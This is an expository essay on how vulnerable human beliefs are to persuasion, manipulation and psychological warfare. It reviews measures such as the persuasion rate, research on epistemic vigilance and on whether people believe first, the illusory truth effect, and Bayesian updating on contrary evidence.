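# How vulnerable human beliefs are to persuasion, manipulation and psychological warfare

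## What persuasion, manipulation and psychological warfare mean, and how belief change is measured

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, without force. Advertisers, candidates, doctors, preachers, fraudsters and armies practise it, and social scientists have studied it for nearly a century. A belief is what someone takes to be true, and an attitude is how far they favour or oppose something. One can change without the other. For example, a voter can come to believe that a tax cut will widen the deficit and still favour it.

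People depend on persuaders because they can check very little for themselves. In *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) note that shoppers learn about products from the firms that sell them, and voters learn about politics from candidates who want their votes. Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this dependence. In 1922 the American writer Walter Lippmann argued that people in power shape citizens' views on matters the citizens have never seen, which undermines the premise of democracy. By 1960 Joseph Klapper had concluded from surveys of voters that mass persuasion mostly reinforces opinions its audience already holds. Both views still have defenders, who disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "influence" for very different things, or compare the effect on people who heard a message with the effect on people who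 only might have heard it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Writers disagree about what counts as persuasion. Some include threats, while others include only reasoned argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, take a middle position. They exclude coercion, which works through incentives nobody could be expected to resist, such as an imminent threat of injury, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. They define persuasion as the remaining influence, which a person could at least in theory resist, and divide it into two kinds.

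Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair a person's decision-making. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also play on someone's emotions without creating a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote these definitions for AI-generated text, but they drew on older work about how people influence one another, and the distinction applies equally to a salesman. The social scientist Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, where a persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator deceives them.

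The distinction depends on the method used, not on whether the outcome is good or bad. For example, someone may give a parent excellent reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction also blurs in ordinary life. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

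A case with no insult or lie is harder to judge. A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, but some evidence suggests that more patients choose surgery after hearing the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon is manipulating them. Those who define manipulation as trickery can point out that the patient has acquired no false belief, although one who also counts misdirected attention as trickery might object. Those who define it as hidden influence will suspect the surgeon, since patients rarely notice the framing. Others define it as pressure, because nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even though everyone can see them. They would not call the surgeon manipulative,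 since neither statement pressures the patient.

Defenders of the surgeon reply that doctors must put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a packed subway car who cannot avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the closing doors. That particular bump was avoidable, even though some bumping was not. A practical test is whether the patient would make the same choice after hearing both figures. If so, the framing did little harm. Otherwise, the surgeon bypassed the patient's judgement while saying only true things. The same doubt applies to anyone who selects which true facts to pass on.

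### Psychological warfare

Psychological warfare is the planned use of communication and other psychological means by a party to a conflict to change what opponents, civilians or neutrals believe, feel or do. The reference entry *Psychological Warfare* credits the British military analyst J. F. C. Fuller with the first known use of the term, in 1920. Official definitions have since varied in breadth. The Propaganda Branch of the US War Department's General Staff recorded a broad sense, in which commanders plan any military operation around the enemy's politics and morale. It also recorded the narrower sense Americans used in the Second World War, which covered propaganda against an enemy and whatever military measures the propaganda needed to work. A US Army text, *Strategical Psychological Warfare*, added neutral countries to the audience.

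These definitions are based on who is communicating and for what purpose, and they allow any method. In one afternoon, an army may openly persuade enemy soldiers by truthfully telling them in a leaflet that they are surrounded, manipulate them with a forged order from their own general, and coerce them by threatening to shell them at dawn. The related term "influence operation" means an organised and usually covert attempt, often by a state, to change opinion or behaviour in a chosen population, in war or peacetime.

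### Two senses of "vulnerable"

Beliefs are vulnerable in one sense if information can change them. Anyone who can learn is vulnerable in this way, and someone who wasn't would ignore even accurate warnings of danger. Vulnerability is more worrying when other people can lead someone to believe things against the evidence or to act against their own interests. Most persuasion experiments measure how much people changed their minds, but seldom establish whether the change was warranted.

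In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgements with a checkable answer, such as whether a particular student had passed a course. All of them saw an AI system's prediction, and some also read a written explanation of it. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not measurably change the accuracy of their decisions. If the researchers had measured only agreement with the AI, they would have mistakenly concluded that the explanations helped people decide.

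Political attitudes can rarely be scored as right or wrong. If a message raises support for a policy by ten points, the audience may have learned something, been misled, or both. To show that people are vulnerable to being misled or harmed, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as a fact with a known answer, money lost, or a choice the person reverses on learning more. People can also make mistakes when they check what others tell them, a process psychologists call epistemic vigilance, by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth.

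### The steps between a message and its effect

A message must reach someone before it can change their beliefs. The political scientist John Zaller described two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *Message to desired action* (Therkelsen and Fiebich, 2001) lists six: reach, attention, understanding, belief, recall and action. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve, according to The Communication Initiative. A workable version has six steps: exposure (the message reaches a person), attention (they notice and understand it), acceptance (they come to agree with it), retention (the change lasts until it matters), action (the change leads them to do something) and spread (they may pass the message on).

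Failure at any step stops the effect from going further. If half the audience dropped out at each of the first five steps, about three people in a hundred would act. A convincing advertisement has no effect if nobody watches it, and one that changes minds in June may not affect an election in November. The sequence is a simplification, because people sometimes act under social pressure without agreeing, and they forward stories they do not believe.

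Attempts at persuasion can lose most people at the early steps. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's social media platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two statements in a conversation with the chatbot. These users were strangers recruited through advertising, whereas people who open a chatbot for their own purposes have already taken the first step. Simon argues more generally that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

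Persuasive effects also tend to shrink over time, so a study that measures them only on the first day can overstate how much belief change lasts. In a survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, both a chatbot and a video of a teacher raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards. Five weeks later, the gain was about 5 points.

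### Kinds of study, and what each can miss

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some respondents to see a message and others to a control group that sees nothing or something irrelevant, then question both groups. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a difference in their answers is evidence that the message caused it. The weakness is that the researchers themselves get the message through the first two steps. Respondents sit and read because they are paid to, no rival message interrupts them, and researchers usually measure the effect by answers given minutes later.

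A field experiment randomly assigns people to receive a message in everyday life. For example, canvassers might knock on the doors of randomly chosen households, and researchers then check public records to see who voted. Many people never get the message, however, and a small effect is hard to distinguish from chance. In one experiment reviewed by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, only 64% of the people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements saw any. Their purchases were 3% higher than the control group's, but even with so many people the difference was not statistically significant. Another limitation is that voting and sales records measure behavior rather than beliefs.

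A natural experiment uses chance circumstances in place of random assignment. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, for instance, compared American towns where cable companies had added the Fox News channel by 2000 with towns where they had not. Such studies can cover whole countries and real elections. Their results are reliable only if the circumstances really were due to chance, and a cable company might add a conservative channel where it expects conservative viewers.

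*Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compares two of these methods. In March 2007, randomly chosen respondents in two national surveys were told that the trust fund for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, would run out in 2018, and that the fund for Social Security, the public pension, would run out in 2040. When asked which programme would run short first, they answered correctly more often than the control group, by 15 percentage points in one survey and 22 in the other. In April the government published its own warning and news outlets reported the same essential facts, but public knowledge barely changed. In one survey, 47% knew the answer before the news and 45% knew it afterwards.

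The findings changed when Barabas and Jerit looked only at people whose main news source had reported the dates. Their knowledge rose by 13 points relative to everyone else's, close to what the survey experiment had found, although the groups were small and the result was borderline. The survey treatment had also made people 11 points more likely to say Medicare was in crisis. The real news produced no detectable shift in that opinion, but with so few respondents, the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting an 11-point shift.

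*Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013) also found larger effects in the laboratory. It used random assignment in both settings, with registered voters in one city and newspaper material. Researchers can only guess how much larger laboratory effects generally are. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Asking people how persuasive a message seems does not solve the problem, because their ratings rarely track how much the message actually persuades anyone.

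### Being assigned a message and receiving it

The Medicare result involves two effects that reports of persuasion research often confuse, the effect of being assigned to a message and the effect of receiving it. The effect of assignment is measured by comparing everyone the sender tried to reach with everyone in the control group, whether or not the message arrived. The effect of receipt covers only the people the message reached. A campaign manager deciding how to spend a budget needs the effect of assignment, while someone asking how vulnerable people's beliefs are usually wants the effect of receipt.

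To estimate the second figure, researchers usually keep the randomised comparison and divide its result by the difference in exposure between the groups. They can't just compare people who received the message with people who did not, because those who answer the door to a canvasser, or watch the evening news, differ from those who don't. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, a gain of 2.4 points. Canvassers reached only 27% of the households assigned to them, so the estimated gain among the people they met was about 9 points (2.4 divided by 0.27).

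### The persuasion rate

That figure still mixes people whom canvassers could have won over with people who were going to vote anyway. The persuasion rate removes the second group. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changes. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the measure, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow used it to compare studies of shoppers, voters, donors and investors:

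f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

Suppose a group mails leaflets urging people to vote, and some recipients show theirs to neighbours in the control group.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yT | Share of the treated group who act | 47.6% |
| yC | Share of the control group who act | 44.6% |
| eT | Share of the treated group who receive the message | 60% |
| eC | Share of the control group who receive it anyway | 10% |
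| y0 | Share who would act if there were no message | 44% |

Turnout is 3 points higher in the treated group. Exposure differs by 50 points between the groups, so the effect among people who received the leaflet is 3 / 0.5, or 6 points. Without the leaflet, 56% of them would not have voted, so the persuasion rate is 6 / 56, or about 11%. The same calculation gives a persuasion rate of about 16% for the New Haven canvassers.

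A persuasive message can therefore have a small average effect. In an illustration by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by only one percentage point, but just 10% of the treatment group receives one and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 50%. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, conclude that a campaign needs a different audience if the people it reaches already agree, or a different message if it fails to move the undecided.

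A persuasion rate is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it, and the number of people a message reached is often a guess. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, uses the same data on behaviour to put the persuasion rate of messages that assign blame at 0.94% if they reached everyone they might have, and at about 9.45% if they reached a tenth of those people.

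*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) raises a deeper objection. The first fraction in the formula describes people who received the message because of their assignment, while y0 describes the whole population, and the two groups may be very different. Suppose 90% of a town already votes, but only half of the people who would open a leaflet vote. If the leaflet persuades 40% of the non-voters who open it, turnout among openers rises by 20 points. Dividing 20 by the 10% of the town that does not vote gives a persuasion rate of 200%, which is impossible. The problem disappears when everyone in the treated group receives the message and nobody in the control group does.

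The formula is also accurate only if the message drives nobody away. If it wins over eight people in a hundred and drives away three, the researcher measures a gain of only five, so the calculated rate is too low. Jun and Lee show that even when a message may drive some people away, the calculated rate is a minimum for the true rate if the net effect is positive and the researcher has measured the effect on the people exposed and knows how many of them would have acted anyway.

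Jun and Lee also ask what share of the people who acted after receiving a message did so because of it. In the leaflet example, 50 of every 100 recipients vote. Forty-four of them would have voted anyway, so the leaflet accounts for 6 of the 50 votes, or 12%.

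## How people decide whether to believe what they are told

Psychologists disagree about how people decide whether to believe a message they have understood. Some think people check almost everything they hear, if only lightly, and are more likely to reject a truth than to accept a lie. Others think people believe what they hear by default, and doubt it only when something makes them suspicious and they have attention to spare.

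### Three checks on what people hear

Other people make mistakes no more often than we do, so if everyone were honest, we would benefit from believing them. But their interests differ from ours, and they sometimes gain by misleading us. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans therefore have mental checks on what others tell them, and that these checks let us trust one another without too much risk. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide only because everyone casually watches everyone else and looks harder when somebody behaves oddly.

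One way people check a claim is to compare it with what they already believe. To understand a sentence, they have to call related beliefs to mind, so they can often notice a contradiction with little extra effort. How they respond depends on how much they trust the speaker and how sure they are of their own belief. Suppose you took Gil to be in his early twenties. If Gil says he is 29, you correct yourself. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, you ignore him. But if Lucy, whom you trust, says Gil must be in his early thirties, you have to lose some confidence either in Lucy or in your own estimate. The check takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs that come to mind, so it can miss a conflict with something the listener knows but isn't thinking about.

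People seem to check whether a statement is true even when nobody asks them to. *You don’t have to believe* (Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, 2009) reported experiments in which three words flashed up one at a time and together made a plainly true or plainly false statement. Participants only had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. According to the philosopher Peters's *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (2017), they were quicker and more accurate when a correctly spelled word completed a true statement or a misspelled word completed a false one. They had evidently assessed the statement's truth within a fraction of a second, although the task didn't require it.

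People also check the source, who must be both competent (they know the answer) and benevolent (they want to share it). A source can meet both conditions on one topic or occasion but not on another. Joan, for example, may be a reliable guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. In a study that Sperber and colleagues describe, people who saw a photograph of a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people did who could look for as long as they liked (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation does not measure whether the ratings were correct.

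Children check sources from an early age. In a typical experiment, a child meets one informant who has been right and another who has been wrong, and then chooses which to believe about something new. Three-year-olds tend to prefer the one with the better record. They also prefer kind informants, even when they have only been told that the informant is kind. When several adults in turn gave the same obviously wrong answer, most three-year-olds still trusted what they saw. At about four, children can also predict that a dishonest person will say something false, and they get better at deceiving others.

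Finally, people check the argument. A speaker who expects to be doubted can give reasons, and a listener who finds them sound can accept the conclusion without trusting the speaker. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, described experiments on this in an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers gave people small logical or mathematical problems that most get wrong while feeling sure they are right. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. Mercier says people change their minds quite easily when they hear a good argument for the right answer. Few political or moral disputes have a proof of this kind, though, so the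 experiments show what argument can do under the best conditions.

Sperber and colleagues call several of their assumptions speculative. The experiments show that people can make each check, but not how often they do so or how often the checks catch a lie.

### Why strongly gullible listeners would have stopped listening

Mercier (2017) builds on this work in *How Gullible Are We?*, which disputes the view that people readily accept harmful messages because they defer too much to others. Versions of that view appear in ancient Greece, Marxism and modern social psychology. He developed the argument in a book, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

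It starts from an idea that the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague put forward in the 1970s and 1980s, that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Otherwise, senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop sending, and receivers who were mostly harmed would evolve to ignore the messages. Some gazelles, for example, jump on the spot when they see wild dogs. A sick or injured gazelle cannot do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal, and both animals avoid a chase that the dogs would lose. Humans depend on communication far more than any other ape does, so our ancestors must have had some way to keep harmful messages from outweighing useful ones.

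Mercier thinks humans started out distrustful and came to accept more of what they were told as they got better at telling good information from bad. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, since they have little reason to trust one another. Because the checks people apply to information let them accept more of it, he calls these checks "open vigilance". Many people instead picture an arms race, in which humans started out gullible and slowly learned to doubt.

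The argument implies only that listening did people more good than harm on average, in the conditions in which humans evolved. A listener who gained from 90 messages and lost a little from ten would still have been better off listening. Conditions are also different now, because strangers with research budgets compete to persuade people who can't question them. Mercier accepts this but thinks it has mainly made people too stubborn. Those who refuse vaccines or believe an election was stolen have nearly always heard the accurate account too, and rejected it.

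Mercier argues that people hold most widespread false beliefs "reflectively": they sincerely assert them but keep them separate from the beliefs that guide their actions. He contrasts two people who believe in a conspiracy. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents becomes frightened and keeps quiet. Someone who says the CIA carried out the September 11 attacks usually says so loudly and in public, which would be reckless if they expected the CIA to behave as they describe. *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, an article on the news site Upworthy Science, describes a similar case from the United States. Millions of people spread a false rumour that a child sex ring was operating from the basement of a Washington pizzeria, but only one stormed the restaurant with a rifle to free the children.

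Such a belief can also be useful to the person who holds it. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people sometimes care less about an idea's content than about whom they share it with. An obscure or implausible idea may even mark out a group better, because outsiders won't adopt it.

### Whether people believe first and check afterwards

The main experimental challenge to this picture came from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who tested a dispute between the philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza held that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The two accounts predict the same result when people have time to finish thinking. But if something interrupts them, Spinoza's account predicts that they will go on believing false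 statements they would otherwise have rejected, while their judgments of true statements will be unaffected.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, told 35 students that they were learning Hopi words. Statements defining nonsense words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", appeared on a screen for eight seconds, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the students had to press a button quickly, which interrupted their thinking. Afterwards they had to say which statements had been true. In a second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was genuine, again with interruptions.

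| Share correctly identified | True, not interrupted | True, interrupted | False, not interrupted | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interruption greatly reduced people's memory of which statements were false, but not of which were true. Guessing doesn't easily explain this, since students who wrongly thought they recognised a new statement were more likely to call it false than true. It also made no difference whether the women learned that a smile was fake before or after they saw it, so a warning in advance did not protect them. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Just speed-reading a false statement about glarks made them more likely to judge it true about ten seconds later.

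The consequences looked more serious in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone. Participants read two crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report and milder in the other. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years. *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*, a Read the Sequences essay on the experiments, reports that distracted readers gave an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 when they made it seem milder. Undistracted readers averaged 7.03 and 6.03. Distraction widened the gap from one year to more than five.

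Sperber and colleagues reply that the Hopi experiment gave the students no reason to be vigilant. The students could infer nothing from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, so they had no use for the information. But someone who hears that "Patrick is a good father" is false can infer a good deal about Patrick. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements of this kind, distracted people did not automatically accept the false ones.

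The same researchers tested whether people can understand a statement without taking a position on it. As Peters describes it, they showed participants a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", and either marked the statement as true, marked it as false, or left it unmarked. Participants then had to say whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised "optimist" faster after a statement marked true than after an unmarked one. If people believed everything they understood, they should have recognised it equally fast in both cases.

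What people already know also affects what they believe. When Richter and colleagues repeated Gilbert's experiment with claims such as "Soft soap is edible", distraction did not lead people to accept falsehoods that they had strong grounds to reject. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) found that people more often mistook false statements for true ones when the statements were plausible, and true statements for false ones when they were implausible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people first accept every statement as true.

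The philosophical paper *Belief* still defends Gilbert's side, pointing out that people draw further conclusions from what they accepted while distracted, as they normally do from their beliefs. The most troubling later result supports neither side completely. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) had 74 students listen to crime reports in which one voice read true statements and another read false ones, and the students knew which was which. The false statements still changed how harshly they judged the criminal, by about as much whether or not they were distracted. The more false statements a student misremembered as true, the more their judgements shifted (a correlation of 0.36). A closer replication of the 1993 experiment, with 43 students, gave much the same result.

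These results count against Gilbert's explanation, because distraction made no difference to the bias. They also suggest that paying attention is not enough to prevent it. Pantazi and colleagues found a weaker bias when the statements came as a list rather than a story, which may be why people have seemed more discerning in experiments that used lists. On the whole, the evidence is against the idea that people automatically believe whatever they understand, but it does suggest that they often remember a claim, especially one that fits into a coherent story, after forgetting that it was false.

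### The presumption of honesty

The communication researcher Timothy Levine reaches a related conclusion without relying on Spinoza's idea that understanding a sentence requires believing it. His truth-default theory holds that people in ordinary conversation normally presume others are honest, and seldom even consider that someone might be lying until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else.

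People are bad at detecting lies from how a speaker looks and sounds. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Sperber and colleagues note that training does little to help, and that adults struggle even when the liars are three years old.

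Because people detect lies so poorly, it makes sense to presume honesty. If 95 of every 100 statements were honest, someone who believed them all would be right 95 times but would be fooled by the five lies. Someone who judged each speaker by demeanour, with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, would be right only about 60 times and would disbelieve 37 of the honest statements.

Sperber and colleagues accept that people usually end up trusting, but object to the idea that people start doubting only when they need to, asking how they could recognise a reason for suspicion if they were not already watching for one. They also think most communication is honest partly because listeners are vigilant, which makes lying less worthwhile. Much of their disagreement with Levine is therefore about how closely people monitor what they hear in the background. Both accounts imply that people are safest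 when a lie conflicts with something they know or when they can see why the speaker might lie, and that a calm manner and a plausible story will often be enough to deceive them.

### The illusory truth effect

Familiarity can also make a claim more believable without any new evidence. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues discovered it in 1977 by asking people to judge the validity of true and false statements on three occasions two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of the effect, quotes one of the false ones: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." People rated statements that were repeated each time as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

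*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest summary of the evidence, combining 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant one. After correcting for this bias, Ye and colleagues estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are). If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones. This effect is small, but a persuader can produce it by saying something twice.

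The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is that people find the statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. When researchers taught people to associate ease with falsehood, repetition made statements seem less true. According to another theory, repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so the statement seems to fit better with everything else the person knows. Under either explanation, a repeated claim seems consistent with a person's existing beliefs because earlier exposure has made it feel like one of them.

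The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people were doing when they first encountered the claim. It was 0.47 standard deviations when they read passively and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting a statement was. When they had to judge whether the statement was true, the effect fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero. The protection from judging truth seems to fade after about two days. Cues that a statement was false, such as an unreliable source or a correction, reversed the effect on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

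Most of these studies used trivia that participants were unlikely to know. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read headlines more cautiously, and that researchers did not always choose headlines whose truth was unclear.

Knowledge gives people only limited protection against repetition. In several experiments, repetition raised people's truth ratings of statements that contradicted facts they knew. Attempts to get the same result with blatant falsehoods failed until *Is Earth a perfect square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) found that repetition also made highly implausible statements seem truer. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean belief, since someone may only move from "certainly false" to "almost certainly false". Knowledge may often fail to help because people don't retrieve the relevant fact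 unless something makes them ask whether the statement is true, which would fit with the benefit of judging a statement's truth at the outset.

More repetition keeps increasing belief, but by smaller amounts. Ratings rose at each of the three sessions in the 1977 experiment. In later experiments with up to 27 exposures, the second exposure made the largest difference and each one after that added less. A slogan that people have already heard hundreds of times probably gains little from another repeat, while a new rumour gains most from its first.

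### Where the checks fail

Mercier's critics mostly accept that people are discerning, but argue that this protects them less than he believes. The anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, in its *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday*, uses an example from Mercier's own life. As a student, he gave twenty euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor who had lost his wallet. In the book, Mercier compares himself to the victims of Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, who around 1850 would greet strangers as old acquaintances and ask whether they trusted him with their watch. Mercier explains that the victims did not fully trust Thompson, but were afraid of making a scene. Traditions of Conflict replies that this is why deception is common, since anyone willing to exploit good manners can do it. The example also shows that a persuader can sometimes get people to act without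 convincing them.

In the review, Mercier writes that people reject messages that don't fit their existing views unless the speaker has earned their trust, shown expertise or given sound arguments. If so, they are poorly defended against lies that do fit. A deceiver can also earn trust by telling the truth for months before abusing it, as some fraudsters do. Checking a speaker's past accuracy, as three-year-olds already do, would then lead people to trust the deceiver.

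Sperber and colleagues concede that vigilance works poorly on large populations. A listener can often tell when two friends heard a story from the same person. This is hard to see across a whole society, so ten people who all heard a rumour from one source can look like ten witnesses. Each retelling also adds a chance of error. If each person passes a story on correctly nine times out of ten, it will survive five retellings intact only 59% of the time. Reputations have the same weakness, since many people trust an authority only because they have heard that others do. Courts, professional qualifications and scientific peer review partly make up for this by checking claims in ways that individuals can't, although people then have to decide which institutions to trust.

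Some claims can't be checked. The blog Traditions of Conflict cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans compete to convince people that they can influence things nobody controls, such as illness or the weather. In this account, scepticism leads to more elaborate performances, but not necessarily to fewer shamans. The blog also describes blacksmith clans among the Mande people of West Africa, who encourage the belief that they have dangerous spiritual powers. Clan members generally believe this themselves, so a listener looking for signs of dishonesty would find none.

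These cases show how vigilance can fail, but they are anecdotes, so we can't use them to judge how often it does. Mercier's stronger reply is that mass propaganda has a disappointing record, which suggests that large audiences are hard to persuade even when they can't question the speaker. His explanation of false beliefs is weaker. It is easy to call a belief "reflective" after people have failed to act on it, but the idea would need to predict which beliefs they will act on. Even if it is right about nearly everyone, the exceptions matter. Almost all of the people who spread the pizzeria rumour stayed at home, but one man went to the pizzeria with a rifle.

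## What happens when evidence contradicts a belief

People usually move a little towards evidence that contradicts their beliefs, even when they dislike it, but the change tends to fade and often leaves their wider opinions as they were. Whether this response is reasonable depends on how far the evidence should have moved them, which depends on how much reason they had to trust its source. Experiments have found that such evidence rarely makes people hold a belief more strongly, contrary to what many psychologists had come to think in the late twentieth century.

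### How far evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to combine an existing belief with new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Someone who thinks a claim is 20% likely gives it odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

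The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. It reflects how much the listener trusts the source on this point. If the source would make the same report either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener has no reason to change their belief.

Suppose three officers each think there is a 20% chance that the enemy will attack a bridge. A captured soldier tells them that an attack is coming, but they disagree about the soldier.

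| What the officer thinks of the soldier | Chance he would say this if an attack is coming | Chance he would say it if not | Likelihood ratio | Officer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a genuine deserter | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| He is repeating camp gossip | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| The enemy sent him to mislead | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 11% |

Counting cases gives the same answers. In 100 such situations, an attack would be coming in 20, and a genuine deserter would report it in 16 of those. He would also wrongly report an attack in 16 of the other 80, so half of his reports would be right.

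All three officers have followed the rule correctly, although one now fears an attack more than before and another fears it less. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) notes that Bayes' rule allows this kind of polarisation when people interpret the same evidence differently. Opposite movement alone therefore doesn't show that anyone is irrational. Following the rule also doesn't ensure that the officers' suspicions are justified. An officer who mistakes an honest deserter for a plant will reach a bad conclusion even though his reasoning is sound.

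People who trust a source equally can also change their beliefs by very different amounts, depending on where they started. A report that multiplies the odds of a claim by four takes someone from 20% confidence to 50%, but takes someone who began at 1% only to about 4%. A researcher who measured the change in percentage points might wrongly conclude that the second person had mostly ignored the report.

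Existing beliefs can also reasonably affect how much people trust new evidence. If a study appeared to show that the Earth is flat, most readers would conclude that the researchers had made a mistake. Those readers would be right to hold the study to a higher standard than one that agreed with everything else they knew.

### The capital punishment experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) provides the best-known evidence that people treat unwelcome facts unfairly. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deterred murder and one that found the opposite. The students saw a brief statement of each result before they read about the study's methods and criticisms of them.

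Supporters of the death penalty found the study that favoured deterrence more convincing, by 3.2 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents found the other study more convincing, by 2.2 points. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's views and find fault with evidence that doesn't. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents less favourable, by 1.7. Lord and his colleagues warned that social science research would often intensify debate rather than calm it.

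However, the researchers measured polarisation by asking students how much their views had changed, not by comparing their attitudes before and after. A student who had just spent an hour finding fault with the other side's evidence might easily feel more certain without having changed their view. There was also no control group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. And when students had seen only the results, supporters and opponents reported moving in the same direction after each study. They diverged once they had read the details and criticisms, which gave them material for counterarguments.

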